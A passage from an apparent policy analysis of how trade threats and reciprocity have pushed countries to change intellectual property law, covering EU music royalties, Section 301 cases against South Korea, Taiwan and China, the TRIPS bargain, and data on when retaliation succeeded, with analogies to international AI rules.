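The small number of chip producers helped the Americans, because an agreement between the United States, Japan and Western Europe covered most of the world's chips. The comparison does not show which of the four factors mattered most, because all four favoured chips and the two laws came from different governments twelve years apart. Separating the factors would require many more such laws, and few exist.

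The loss from staying out is the easiest of the four to connect to a government's choice. Japan would have lost protection for products it was selling in large numbers, whereas the United States lost little. If a law admitted foreign AI products only from countries with similar rules, but developers could satisfy it by opening a local office, countries without such rules would also lose little.

### The European argument over music royalties

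Since 2020 the EU's Court of Justice has stopped member states from imposing material reciprocity on their own. The first case concerned recorded music. When a European radio station or bar plays a record, it pays a fee that the performers and the record company share. American AM and FM stations pay them nothing. The WIPO treaty on performances lets a country opt out of requiring this fee, and lets other countries deny the fee to its performers in return.

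In Ireland, the company that collected these fees withheld the performers' share from Americans, and RAAP, a society representing performers, objected. The Court ruled for RAAP in September 2020. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU court rules on music royalties row* reports that, under the ruling, a member state could not exclude performers because they came from outside the European Economic Area, but the EU legislature could introduce such limits if they respected the right to intellectual property. The European Copyright Society points out that the Court ruled this way even though the performances treaty itself allows countries to withhold the share.

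Several countries then had to change their laws. *European performance income & US repertoire*, a timeline by IMPALA, the association of European independent record companies, dates the Dutch change to 2021 and the Danish one to early 2024. Sweden announced its change later in 2024, and Ireland in April 2026. The Danish and Swedish governments called their changes temporary and wanted the EU to restore reciprocity.

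In October 2024 the Court extended the same reasoning to furniture design in *Kwantum v Vitra*, a case about the Eames chair. According to IMPALA, six governments asked the Commission for legislation that December. In a joint letter published by the Government of Sweden, member states sought rules on reciprocity for copyright as well as for music payments.

The Commission moved slowly. Members of the European Parliament argued in *Parliamentary question* (2025) that Europe needed reciprocity to keep up trade pressure on countries that did not follow its legal norms. In May 2026 the Commission announced that it was considering material reciprocity for the music fee to stop royalties from going abroad, which is a different aim from persuading other countries to change their laws. *US Coalition Fights to Save $300M in EU Music Royalties* (Houghton, 2026) reports that American recordings make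 up more than a third of the songs on European radio. Europe therefore saves money by refusing to pay, even if American law never changes.

A further consultation, which covered the music fee, closed on 3 November 2026. In *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), European Pirates had already asked the Commission to check its plan against TRIPS and to study the effect on performers, some of whom might be worse off under the plan.

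IMPALA argues that reciprocity works, and credits it for the partial rights that China and Japan have introduced for performers and labels. It offers no evidence that those governments acted for this reason, and its members would gain from reciprocity. The American record suggests otherwise, since many European countries refused to pay Americans for years before 2020 and American radio stations still paid nothing.

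The prospect of losing European royalties has at least made American musicians lobby harder. In July 2026 thirteen American music organisations wrote to the US trade representative that nearly $300 million a year in royalties was at risk, and that 21 of the 27 EU countries now pay Americans. SoundExchange (2026), which collects digital royalties, published the letter. IMPALA estimates that the ruling would move €125 million a year to the United States. The American organisations asked Washington to fight the plan, with trade measures if necessary, and supported the American Music Fairness Act, a bill that would make radio stations pay. Later that month 58 artists urged Congress to pass the bill, citing the threatened European loss (Houghton, 2026, *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms*).

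The bill still had only about a dozen co-sponsors, according to ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026). The broadcasters' association, which represents more than 8,300 stations, opposed it. IMPALA believes that American radio royalties would be worth many billions, so the stations have far more to lose from the bill than the musicians do in Europe.

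## Case histories: South Korea, Taiwan, China and the bargain behind TRIPS

In the early 1980s South Korean, Taiwanese and Chinese authors and inventors sold little abroad, so American companies whose work was copied in those countries would have gained little by threatening to copy in return. But all three countries wanted to sell clothes, shoes and electronics to Americans, so the companies asked Washington to make access to the American market depend on how a country treated American patents and copyrights.

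### How American companies made copying a trade issue

Until then, governments had negotiated over patents and copyright mainly at WIPO. Developing countries had a majority there, and in the early 1980s they were pressing for patent rules that would suit importers better. American drug, film and software companies wanted to move these negotiations to trade talks, where their government had something valuable to offer or withdraw.

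They had good access to the officials in charge. Edmund Pratt, head of the drug company Pfizer, chaired the business committee that advised the president on trade negotiations, and John Opel of IBM led its work on intellectual property. In 1984 the film, music, publishing and software associations formed the International Intellectual Property Alliance. The next year it told the government that piracy in ten countries was costing its industries about $1.3 billion a year. Estimates like this are too high if they count every pirated copy as a lost sale, and this one came from companies that wanted the government to act.

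Congress gave the companies most of what they wanted in the trade act of 1984. In *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, an analysis written for Congress, Schwarzenberg (2020) explains that the 1984 act extended the president's power to retaliate so that it covered disputes over intellectual property. Congress also told the president to consider intellectual property when granting special low tariffs to poorer countries. Sykes thought threats to withdraw these low rates were among the easiest to justify.

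The political scientist Susan Sell argues in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) that a dozen American companies were largely responsible for TRIPS. She shows convincingly that they set the agenda, but it is less clear how far they would have got without the record US trade deficits, which made politicians of both parties want to be tough on foreign trade practices.

### From complaint to tariff

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) handles Section 301 cases. They go through five steps:

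1. A company, trade association or union files a petition, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. Since 1984 USTR has also been able to open a case itself.
2. USTR asks the foreign government for talks and invites public comment. If the complaint concerns a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR is supposed to use the agreement's own procedure for disputes.
3. USTR decides whether the practice justifies action. A breach of a trade agreement does. So does a practice that USTR considers "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce, even if it breaks no international rule.
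4. USTR can then put tariffs on the country's goods, including goods that have nothing to do with the complaint. It must normally act against a breach of an agreement, but has a choice if the practice is only unreasonable.
5. USTR monitors any settlement and can act again if the other country does not carry it out. Tariffs lapse after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks to keep them.

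The word "unreasonable" in the third step let USTR use the law against countries that had never promised to protect American work.

In 1988 Congress created an annual review of intellectual property, known as Special 301. USTR publishes the results each spring and sorts the worst offenders into a Watch List, a Priority Watch List and, at the highest level, Priority Foreign Countries. Only the last category triggers a deadline for deciding whether to open a Section 301 case. In April 2026 USTR (2026) reviewed more than 100 trading partners, put 25 on the two lists and named Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country, which gave USTR 30 days to decide whether to investigate. It opened the investigation on 29 May, one day before the deadline, and the notice from USTR (2026) already proposed to find that Vietnam's conduct justified action.

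A government on the lower lists can therefore see a penalty coming years ahead and negotiate first. But American companies supply much of the evidence, and the lists include governments not known for piracy. In 2026, for example, USTR added the European Union to the Watch List, partly because of its rules on drugs and digital copyright.

### South Korea

In November 1985 the Reagan administration opened a Section 301 case against South Korea. Korean copyright law did not protect most foreign books. Korean patents covered ways of making drugs and chemicals but not the substances themselves, so a local firm could sell an American drug if it found another way to make it. Korea imported far more intellectual property than it exported, and in 1986 the United States bought about 40% of its exports.

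The Korean government settled in July 1986. By July 1987 it had a new copyright law, a separate law on software, and patent protection for drugs and chemicals. It joined the Universal Copyright Convention that October.

This is strong evidence that threats can work. Korea gave way in under nine months, though it then had few authors or drug makers with anything to protect abroad. The threat may have seemed larger than the case because Washington was also pursuing Korea over its insurance market, and Korean ministers had reason to worry about a broader turn against their exports.

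The settlement, which Korea accepted under threat from the United States, gave American companies more than it gave others. Korea promised them special protection for some drugs that they had patented at home before the new law, and the European Community wanted the same for its companies. When Korea refused, the Community withdrew its low tariffs on Korean goods, starting in 1988.

Korea took much longer to enforce the law than to pass it. Shops went on selling pirated textbooks, videos and software, and USTR put Korea on its first Priority Watch List in 1989. Korea remained on one list or another until 2009.

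By then Korean companies had their own reasons to want protection. Korea spent well under 1% of its national income on research and development in 1980 and nearly 2% in 1990. In the late 1980s Samsung had to pay for memory-chip patents after Texas Instruments sued it. In 2022 Samsung received more American patents than any other company. Korean films, pop music and games began to sell abroad in the 2000s, which gave the government a reason to act against piracy apart from USTR's threat. That threat explains when Korea passed its laws, but the growth of these companies better explains why it later enforced them.

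### Taiwan

Taiwan depended even more on the American market, which took nearly half of its exports in the mid-1980s. Taiwan was also the best-known source of counterfeit goods, from watches to Apple computers. Under American pressure, it strengthened its copyright law in 1985 and allowed patents on drugs and chemicals in 1986. In 1989, negotiators from the two sides agreed on a copyright treaty.

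Piracy continued, and in April 1992 USTR named Taiwan a Priority Foreign Country. Taiwan promised within weeks to rewrite its laws, and its legislature passed a new copyright act in June. In January 1993 the legislature approved the copyright treaty but attached eight reservations, several on points that mattered to American companies. USTR threatened retaliation again, and in April the legislature removed the reservations.

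The order of events leaves little doubt that the tariff changed the legislators' minds, but it was probably not their only concern. Taiwan had no formal diplomatic relations with the United States and depended on it for defence, so a quarrel was riskier for its government than for Korea's.

In *To Steal a Book Is an Elegant Offense* (1995, chapter "As Pirates Become Proprietors"), the legal scholar William Alford gave American pressure some credit for Taiwan's new statutes. He thought people took them seriously because of deeper changes, including the growth of Taiwanese companies with their own technology and the end of one-party rule, which made courts and private rights matter more.

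Later events support him. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sued SMIC, a rival in mainland China, for taking its trade secrets, and won a $175 million settlement in 2005. Taiwan opened a specialised intellectual property court in 2008, and USTR took Taiwan off the Watch List in January 2009. In 2013 Taiwan made it a crime to take trade secrets for use abroad, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Its chip industry wanted that law at least as much as any foreign company did.

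### The bargain behind TRIPS

Threatening one country at a time was slow, and the European Community's quarrel with Korea showed that a deal with one country could cause trouble with others. Pratt and Opel wanted a single set of minimum rules backed by trade penalties. In 1986 they formed the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American companies. In 1988 the committee and business federations in Europe and Japan published a joint proposal.

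Governments opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks in September 1986. India and Brazil wanted to keep patents out of the talks or limit the negotiations on intellectual property to counterfeit goods. In October 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on drugs. In April 1989 the developing countries agreed to negotiate minimum standards for intellectual property. The United States lifted the tariffs in 1990, when Brazil's new president promised a patent law, but Brazil did not pass one until 1996, by which time TRIPS required it.

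The agreement that ministers signed in Marrakesh in April 1994 set far more detailed rules than the Berne Convention of 1886. It included:

- patents of at least 20 years from filing in nearly every field of technology, including drugs
- copyright for software as well as books
- protection for trade secrets
- a duty to provide courts, customs checks and criminal penalties that can stop copying in practice.

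TRIPS also required members to extend any advantage they gave one country's rights owners to owners from all other member countries. That rule would have prevented South Korea's special deal with the United States.

Developing countries expected three things in return for accepting TRIPS. Rich countries would end their import quotas on textiles and clothing and open their markets to more farm goods. WTO judges would settle disputes, so that poorer countries would no longer face American threats under Section 301.

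Rich countries had until 1996 to comply with TRIPS, and developing countries had until 2000. A country that had never given patents on drugs or chemicals could wait until 2005 to introduce them. The poorest countries had until 2006, and the WTO has since extended their general deadline to 2034.

A good deal of evidence supports the complaint that this was an unequal exchange. Rich countries had ten years to end the textile quotas, and the rules let them keep nearly half of the trade under quota until the last day. The goods they freed first were mostly ones that the quotas had never really restricted. When the quotas ended in 2005 and imports of Chinese clothing surged, the United States and the EU negotiated new limits on them. Farm subsidies also survived. The economist Phillip McCalman estimated in 2001 that stronger patents would transfer large sums between countries, with the United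 States gaining the most. The size of his figures is uncertain because they depend on how much patents are worth in countries that had not yet granted them, but the direction of the transfers agrees with Grossman and Lai's model.

The promise of relief from threats was also weaker than it looked. WTO rules oblige members to bring disputes under WTO agreements to the WTO. But Schwarzenberg notes that under American law, USTR may find a country's intellectual property protection unreasonable even if the country complies with TRIPS.

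Some developing countries signed TRIPS because their officials expected to gain from textiles. The political scientist Richard Steinberg stressed a harsher reason in a 2002 article. The United States and the European Community made the whole package, including TRIPS, a condition of joining the WTO, and then withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused TRIPS would have lost its legal right to their low tariffs on everything it sold them. That penalty was much bigger than any Section 301 tariff, and they could impose it without singling out a country.

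TRIPS has lasted more than 30 years, and no member has left the WTO over it. But leaving would also mean giving up every other WTO right, so their staying doesn't show whether they think the patent rules are worthwhile. Many have applied the rules as narrowly as they could. India introduced drug patents at the 2005 deadline, but its law refuses patents on minor changes to known drugs, which protects its generic drug makers. In 2001, during the AIDS crisis, developing countries won a WTO declaration that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health.

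### China: three agreements in under five years

China had passed trademark, patent and copyright laws by 1990, but it gave no patents on drugs and hardly protected foreign books, music or software. USTR named it a Priority Foreign Country in 1991. Over the next five years the two countries came close to a trade war three times. China threatened tariffs of its own each time, and the two sides settled at or near the deadline.

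| Date of agreement | American threat | What China promised |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 1992 | Tariffs on about $1.5 billion of goods | To join the Berne Convention, patent drugs and pass a law on trade secrets |
| 26 February 1995 | 100% tariffs on $1.08 billion of goods | A detailed plan of raids, customs checks and special enforcement teams |
| 17 June 1996 | Tariffs on about $2 billion of goods | To close pirate disc factories and police the rest |

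The threats were credible because China was selling more to Americans every year. By American figures, US imports from China rose from $19 billion in 1991 to $51 billion in 1996.

China kept its 1992 promises to change its laws almost exactly. It joined the Berne Convention in October 1992 and allowed patents on drugs from January 1993. But American officials counted 29 factories in southern China making some 75 million compact discs a year, far more than Chinese buyers could absorb, and exporting many of them. The 1995 agreement was therefore about enforcement. Sixteen months later the two governments needed another, because most of the factories were still running. China closed 15 of them in 1996.

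In *From Pirates to Partners* (2000), the law professor Peter Yu described US-China disputes over intellectual property as a cycle of threat, counter-threat, last-minute deal and relapse. He thought the cycle made Chinese officials resentful and damaged American credibility. He thought the United States should instead help create Chinese owners of intellectual property, who would want the law enforced.

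Alford had reached a similar view from history. He argued that imperial China controlled publishing mainly to protect the state's authority and never developed the idea that authors own their work. In the early twentieth century, foreign governments pressed China to pass intellectual property laws, which failed because few Chinese knew of them or had a use for them. He expected laws written to satisfy USTR in the 1990s to fail too.

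*The Politics of Piracy* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Mertha, examines which officials had to carry out China's promises. Trade threats reached ministers in Beijing, who could write statutes. But copyright enforcement fell to a small, weak agency, and local governments often had a stake in the factories. Trademark enforcement was stronger, although trademarks mattered less in the high-level talks. Foreign companies hired investigators and worked directly with local officials, and two rival agencies competed to run the raids. Mertha's account, based on interviews, explains the gap between law and practice better than Alford's argument from legal culture, because trademark and copyright enforcement differed within the same culture.

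None of the three authors denies that threats moved China. Without those threats, it would be hard to explain why China introduced drug patents within a year of the 1992 deal, when it had almost no new drugs to protect. The three authors' evidence concerns what happened afterwards, when enforcement depended on people whom tariffs did not affect.

### After China joined the WTO

China entered the WTO in December 2001 and had to comply with TRIPS without a transition period. It revised its patent, copyright and trademark laws in 2000 and 2001 to qualify. This time the inducement was a reward, because membership ended the yearly debate in the US Congress over whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods, which had created uncertainty for exporters since 1990.

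Over the next decade China gained many domestic owners of intellectual property. By 2011 its patent office received more applications than any other, though that figure exaggerates the change because local governments paid people to file. Chinese courts now hear several hundred thousand intellectual property lawsuits a year, nearly all between Chinese parties, which is better evidence. China opened specialised courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2014, when the United States was not threatening it with tariffs over copying. This supports Yu's prediction about domestic owners and Khan's account of Chinese films.

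American complaints meanwhile shifted from pirated discs to advanced technology. In 2018 USTR concluded that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology, stole trade secrets by hacking, discriminated in licensing and funded purchases of American firms. China denied forcing transfers. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) adds that Washington also wanted to act against China's industrial plans early, before subsidised companies in fields such as electric cars began exporting on a large scale.

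### The tariffs of 2018 and the Phase One deal

USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) shows how the dispute escalated. In July and August 2018 the United States put 25% tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. China retaliated, and in September the United States put 10% on another $200 billion. It raised that rate to 25% in May 2019, accusing China of retreating from commitments made in the talks. In September 2019 it put 15% on part of the remaining Chinese imports. China's tariffs eventually covered $110 billion of American goods.

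In the 1990s China settled before any tariff took effect. In the dispute that began in 2018, it absorbed four rounds of tariffs over about 18 months and then signed a limited deal. By 2018 it was far richer and sold to many more countries, so a tariff of the same size would have hurt it less.

Trump and the Chinese vice premier, Liu He, signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. Under its terms on intellectual property, if the owner of a trade secret shows that a rival had access to it and is using materially the same information, the rival has to prove it did nothing wrong. China must extend drug patents to make up for unreasonable delays in granting them. Officials may not require or press a foreign company to transfer technology, even informally. If the two governments can't settle a complaint in 90 days, either may take "proportionate" action without a ruling from an outside judge.

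China also promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years, measured against 2017 levels. It bought about 57% of the total it had committed to, partly because of the pandemic. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought the purchases let China avoid the harder questions. Its negotiators had put off most of the American complaints about industrial policy to a second phase, which never happened.

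In return, the United States cancelled one planned round of tariffs and halved another to 7.5%, but it kept the 25% rate on about $250 billion of goods. That weakened China's incentive to comply, because most of the tariffs would remain even if it did.

### What China changed

Mark Cohen, an American lawyer who took part in earlier talks with China, has compared the promises with the results. In his blog post, China IPR's *Regifting, Signaling, and Implementation* (2026), he objects that American reports often treat a new Chinese rule as a result without examining whether it binds the courts or whether foreigners use it. He calls a promise to do what Chinese law already allowed "regifting", and a weak or temporary measure "wait-it-out". The table draws on his accompanying chart, China IPR's *Comparing IP Commitments and Implementation* (2026), and on USTR's assessment, reprinted in China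 IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

| Subject | Formal change | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cases over trade secrets | Competition law amended in 2019, court guidance in 2020 | Foreigners make limited use of it; courts could already issue early injunctions |
| Criminal cases over trade secrets | Criminal law amended | Since 2025, prosecutors must show actual losses or illegal gains |
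| Bad-faith trademark filings | Law, regulations and examination rules changed | Foreigners use the remedies widely, but complaints continue |
| Disputes over drug patents before a copy is approved | Patent law of 2020, detailed rules in 2021 | The system works, with a nine-month pause on approval, but few court rulings exist |
| Protection of drug test data | Regulation in force from 15 May 2026 | Officials have still to write the details |

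On paper, China has done much of what it promised, though sometimes late. Two of the changes came before the deal. China amended its competition law in 2019, during the talks. In March 2019 it revised licensing rules that the United States had challenged at the WTO a year earlier, and USTR accepted that this met its concerns. The tariffs and the WTO case overlapped, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which of them persuaded China.

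Practice is harder to judge. USTR reported in 2024 that the conduct that prompted the original tariffs had continued and in some respects worsened. In 2026 it called the pace of reform slow and pointed out that China publishes fewer court decisions than it did five years earlier, which makes China's claims about enforcement harder to check. USTR has an interest in finding fault, because its findings justify its tariffs. Cohen has less reason to find fault but sees much the same gap, though he gives China more credit in his chart for trademarks and drug patents.

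The tariffs have meanwhile gained American supporters. USTR extended most of them in 2024 and raised some, and they now range from 7.5 to 100 percent, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026). In October 2026, USTR kept the tariffs on the first $50 billion of goods after American businesses asked it to, Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reported. Companies that benefit from a tariff will want to keep it even if China gives way, much as American printers kept the manufacturing clause in place long after 1891.

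### The compliance investigation of 2025

On 24 October 2025 USTR opened a new Section 301 case on whether China had kept the Phase One agreement. USTR listed intellectual property, forced technology transfer, farm goods, financial services and purchases that had fallen $217 billion short. Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* points out that Section 306 of the same act already covers settlements that a country fails to carry out, so USTR could have acted without a new case. The think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to USTR for Its Section 301 Investigation* (2025) that China was not a reliable partner and did not intend to change.

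The timing suggests another purpose. Trump was to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, within days, and observers saw the case as leverage for that meeting, according to Transport Topics' *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe of China's Compliance with Phase I Deal* cites a press report that Trump raised the possibility of dropping the case as part of a deal. The two leaders agreed a truce on tariffs and export controls, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the investigation would go on. The public hearing took place on 16 December, according to its transcript, USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025).

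The case appears to have produced no finding since. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced results that included 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* listed the American investigations, and those China had opened in reply, among the unsettled matters. *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs*, a note by the law firm Steptoe on the tariff review that began that month, still described the compliance case as ongoing.

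USTR has since moved faster on other grounds. After American courts struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, the administration turned to Section 301 to replace them. *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws* (Datoc, 2026) described the first large set in July. In November USTR (2026) found excess factory capacity in 14 economies unreasonable and proposed action against them. China responded cautiously, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff* (2026) reported that it would hold back most of its own extra tariffs until January and adjust them in light of what Washington did under Section 301.

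In the 1990s USTR threatened tariffs to get better protection for American work. By 2026 Washington was using the law behind those threats to raise tariffs on dozens of countries for reasons unrelated to copying, and a complaint about copying was one of several things it could trade for aircraft orders and soybean purchases. A Chinese official deciding whether to spend money and political effort on enforcing trade secret law would have good reason to doubt that doing so would lower any tariff.

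## Counts of trade threats and authorised retaliation: how often they worked

Famous cases such as South Korea's 1986 settlement and China's last-minute deals in the 1990s can give a misleading picture of how often American trade threats worked. Most threats concerned more ordinary goods, such as pasta, footwear and canned fruit, and many achieved little. Several researchers have tried to count them all.

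### How often Section 301 worked

In *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, Elliott and Bayard (1994) judged 35 of the 72 Section 301 cases that ended between 1975 and 1993 at least partly successful. The cases set off no major trade wars, but most brought American exporters no large gains. Elliott and Bayard advised the US government to take its complaints to the new WTO where it could.

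Elliott and Richardson (1997), in *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, extended the sample to 87 cases and graded the results more finely:

- In 12 cases the two sides reached no agreement.
- In 30 they reached an agreement that the other country never carried out or later reversed.
- In 34 the agreement settled some of the American complaints.
- In 11 it settled nearly all of them.

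Of the 87 cases, the 45 that settled at least some complaints were counted as successes and the other 42 as failures. This gave a success rate of 52%, but it would have been 86% if every signed agreement had counted as a success. Failures were therefore much more often due to broken promises than to refusals.

The 52% rate is also weak evidence of how strong American threats were in general, because it covers only the disputes that went ahead. A government that is sure to lose will usually give in before a case starts, and Washington will seldom open a case it is sure to lose. The remaining cases are the uncertain ones, which tend to split about evenly, as lawsuits do.

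Elliott and Richardson based their grades on company petitions, press reports, follow-up reports by USTR and interviews with participants. A success therefore means informed people thought the US government had got what it asked for, whether or not the demand was reasonable.

They also had to grade recent cases quickly. Brazil promised new patent and copyright laws in 1994 and missed both deadlines, so they counted the case as a failure. Brazil passed a patent law in 1996, about two years late. Taiwan's copyright promises of 1992 count as a partial success, although Taiwan took another 18 months to pass the necessary laws and enforce them adequately.

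### Which governments gave way

Elliott and Richardson then estimated how much each feature of a case changed the chance of success, holding the others constant, and found that three had a clear effect.

The first was dependence on the American market. The average target's exports to the United States were worth 6.5% of its national product. A country whose share was about seven percentage points higher was about 13 percentage points more likely to give way.

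Success was also more likely when the United States had a large trade deficit with the target, and the likelihood rose by about 12 percentage points for each extra $10 billion of deficit. Elliott and Richardson treat the deficit as a crude sign of "low reciprocity", because politicians often see it that way. The deficit may also partly reflect a weaker ability to retaliate, since a country that sells much more to Americans than it buys from them has fewer American goods to tax. But Elliott and Bayard used a more direct measure, whether the country had retaliated before, and found that it made no clear difference. That may be because Washington avoided opening cases against countries known for retaliating.

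The kind of barrier had the largest effect. The United States was about 44 percentage points more likely to succeed against a tariff or quota at the border than against other barriers, such as regulations, subsidies or weak patent laws. The table shows how the kind of barrier combined with dependence on the American market.

| Target's exports to the US, as a share of its national product | Successes against border barriers | Successes against other practices |
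|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| 3% to 10% | 11 of 13 | 12 of 29 |
| Under 3% | 4 of 9 | 5 of 21 |
| All targets | 20 of 27 | 25 of 60 |

Some of these groups are very small, but the pattern is consistent. The United States usually got countries that depended heavily on its market to change their domestic policies, but seldom succeeded with others.

This matters more for AI than any other result in the data, because nearly everything that governments want from one another in AI is a domestic rule, such as a ban on distillation, a duty to test models before release or serious policing of stolen model weights. A government can remove a quota with one order, and foreign exporters will know whether it did so when their next shipment arrives. A testing rule needs legislators to pass it, regulators to apply it and companies to obey it, and a foreign government can easily observe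 only the first of these. Elliott and Richardson suggest that border cases also went better because American complaints about them were simpler and looked more legitimate.

Copying does not seem to have been an unusually hard subject for trade threats, since cases about intellectual property and services ended about as well as cases about older trade complaints. After American drug companies filed a petition in 1988, Chile promised a better patent law and adopted one slightly behind schedule, even though the statistical model gave that case only a 29% chance of success. Overall, the model classified 72% of the cases correctly, while predicting success in every case would have been right 52% of the time.

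The age of the sample is a bigger problem. The average American deficit in these cases was $10 billion, while the deficit in goods with China was about $420 billion in 2018. With that figure, the formula predicts almost certain American success against China, yet the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 won only the limited Phase One deal. The other measure makes China look like a hard target. Chinese sales to the United States are now worth less than 3% of China's GDP, which would put a demand for new Chinese AI rules in the group where the United States succeeded in 5 of 21 cases.

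### Threats announced and threats carried out

Opening a Section 301 case already implies a threat. Washington can escalate by publishing a list of goods it will tax, and then by taxing them. Benavente (2010), in *Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism*, compared these steps in 117 cases opened between 1975 and 2009. The target at least partly met the American demands in 69 of them (59%).

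| What Washington did | Cases | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Announced no retaliation | 73 | 43 |
| Threatened it, without a GATT or WTO ruling | 14 | 10 |
| Carried it out, without a ruling | 18 | 6 |
| Threatened it, carried it out or accepted compensation after winning a ruling | 12 | 10 |

The table does not prove Benavente's claim that sanctions are counter-productive. Governments impose sanctions only on targets that have already refused to give in, so the sanctioned targets were the most stubborn from the start. The low success rate does show that a target that has held out until the tariffs arrive will probably keep holding out.

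Cases with announced threats succeeded slightly more often than cases without them, but the difference disappeared once Benavente controlled for the other features of each case. Elliott and Richardson also looked for an effect from public threats and found none. They suspected that publicity had sometimes stiffened resistance, which is also a risk of Sykes's proposal to commit officials in public. Every target already knew that Washington might retaliate, so these comparisons measure only the added effect of announcing the threat.

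Whether the target thinks the demand is fair may matter as well. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc studied Section 301 threats up to 2000 and found that governments were less willing to give in to threats they considered illegitimate. This effect is hard to separate from that of the kind of barrier, because a quota is more likely than a domestic regulation to break a trade commitment. An American demand that another country pass a law against distillation would be at a disadvantage on both counts, since no treaty requires such a law and American companies use the technique too.

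Benavente also studied the GATT and the WTO, where complete successes were concentrated among disputes that the United States brought and settled before any ruling. The United States won nearly all it wanted in 11 of 24 such settlements, but in only 5 of 21 cases in which a panel ruled in its favour. The political scientist Eric Reinhardt suggests that a government has a reason to compromise before a ruling because it is unsure whether it will lose. Once it knows the result, a government that never intended to comply has nothing to gain by settling.

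Where no international rule covered the subject, governments usually did not keep their promises. In nine cases the United States complained about such a subject to a GATT or WTO member and announced no retaliation. One case ended in partial success and six in agreements that were not carried out. AI is in much the same position now, although nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Benavente took most of the grades for the first 91 cases from Elliott and Bayard and graded the later cases herself, so her figures are not an independent check on the older ones.

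All three datasets also miss threats that worked before anyone filed a complaint. Elliott and Richardson added eight cases in which a government negotiated to avoid a formal investigation, but they could only find those mentioned in the press or in official reports. In 1989 South Korea and Taiwan made promises to avoid being named as priority targets, and both then failed to keep them. Benavente has no doubt that Section 301 helped to bring about TRIPS. If so, counts of Section 301 cases probably omit the statute's greatest success.

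### Retaliation with the WTO's permission

Since 1995 a country that wins a WTO dispute has been able to ask for permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply. Arbitrators set the limit, which should equal the trade the winner is losing. Sykes thought this kind of retaliation, which answers a broken promise, was the easiest to defend.

Governments have filed more than 640 WTO disputes, but Froese (2024), in *Negative Reciprocity*, found only 26 that reached the retaliation stage. The United States was the offender in 18 of them. Froese judged that retaliation, or the prospect of it, helped to settle 19 of the 26 and played no part in six, while one was still open.

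His test is generous. In 11 of the 26 disputes, the process of authorising retaliation stopped before anyone could use it, and he gives the prospect of retaliation some credit in seven of those. He also does not compare these disputes with similar ones in which nobody sought to retaliate, so his case histories are more useful than his totals.

| Practice | Retaliation allowed per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
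| American tax breaks for exporters | $4.04 billion for the EU | Congress repealed them after EU tariffs had climbed from 5% to 14% |
| American labels showing where meat came from | C$1.055 billion for Canada | Congress repealed the law after Canada published its list of targets |
| European rules on importing bananas | $191.4 million for the United States | The EU agreed to new rules in 2001 |
| European ban on beef treated with hormones | $116.8 million for the United States | The EU kept a ban and opened a limited quota for other beef |
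| American copyright exemption for music played in bars and shops | €1.22 million for the EU | The United States paid $3 million into a fund and kept the exemption |

The size of the penalty evidently mattered, and so did the choice of industries to penalise. In the banana dispute the United States put tariffs on French cheese and Scottish cashmere, whose makers had no stake in the banana trade and good reason to complain to their governments. The tariffs on textile machinery and tobacco that Europe prepared in 1986 put similar pressure on American politicians.

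The hormone dispute shows how hard it is to change a domestic rule that the public supports. Europeans believed that hormones in beef were dangerous, and ten years of American tariffs did not change their minds. The American meat labels were also a domestic rule, but meat processors opposed them while many ranchers wanted them. The effect of a foreign threat over an AI safety rule would probably also depend on how much support the rule has at home. If companies are already lobbying against the rule, the threat gives them another argument. If voters think the rule protects them from a real danger, they may be willing to put up with the retaliation.

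In the music dispute, the WTO found that the United States had broken the copyright rules in TRIPS by letting many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States had spent a decade demanding that other countries change their laws, but after losing, it paid a small sum and did not change its own.

### Small countries and the right to copy

A small country's tariffs mostly hurt its own consumers. WTO rules therefore allow a country that wins a dispute to withdraw other benefits when tariffs would not be practicable or effective. These benefits include the protection that TRIPS gives to foreign owners of intellectual property. Consumers in the retaliating country gain because copies are cheaper than originals. The cost falls on film studios, record labels and drug companies, which have influence with their own government.

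Ecuador was the first country to win this right. In 2000 arbitrators found that European banana rules were costing it $201.6 million a year, more than it could recover by taxing the European consumer goods it imported. They let it suspend protection for European recordings, industrial designs and geographical names such as those of wines. Ecuador never did so, and in 2001 it reached an agreement with the EU on bananas. The right to copy may have helped Ecuador in the negotiations, but the United States was also taxing European goods over the same rules, so it is impossible to tell how much the right added.

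Ecuador would have found the right awkward to use in any case. The arbitrators pointed out that other countries would still have to protect European work, so Ecuador could not have exported its copies. Few investors would build a factory to make copies when the right to do so would end as soon as Europe complied.

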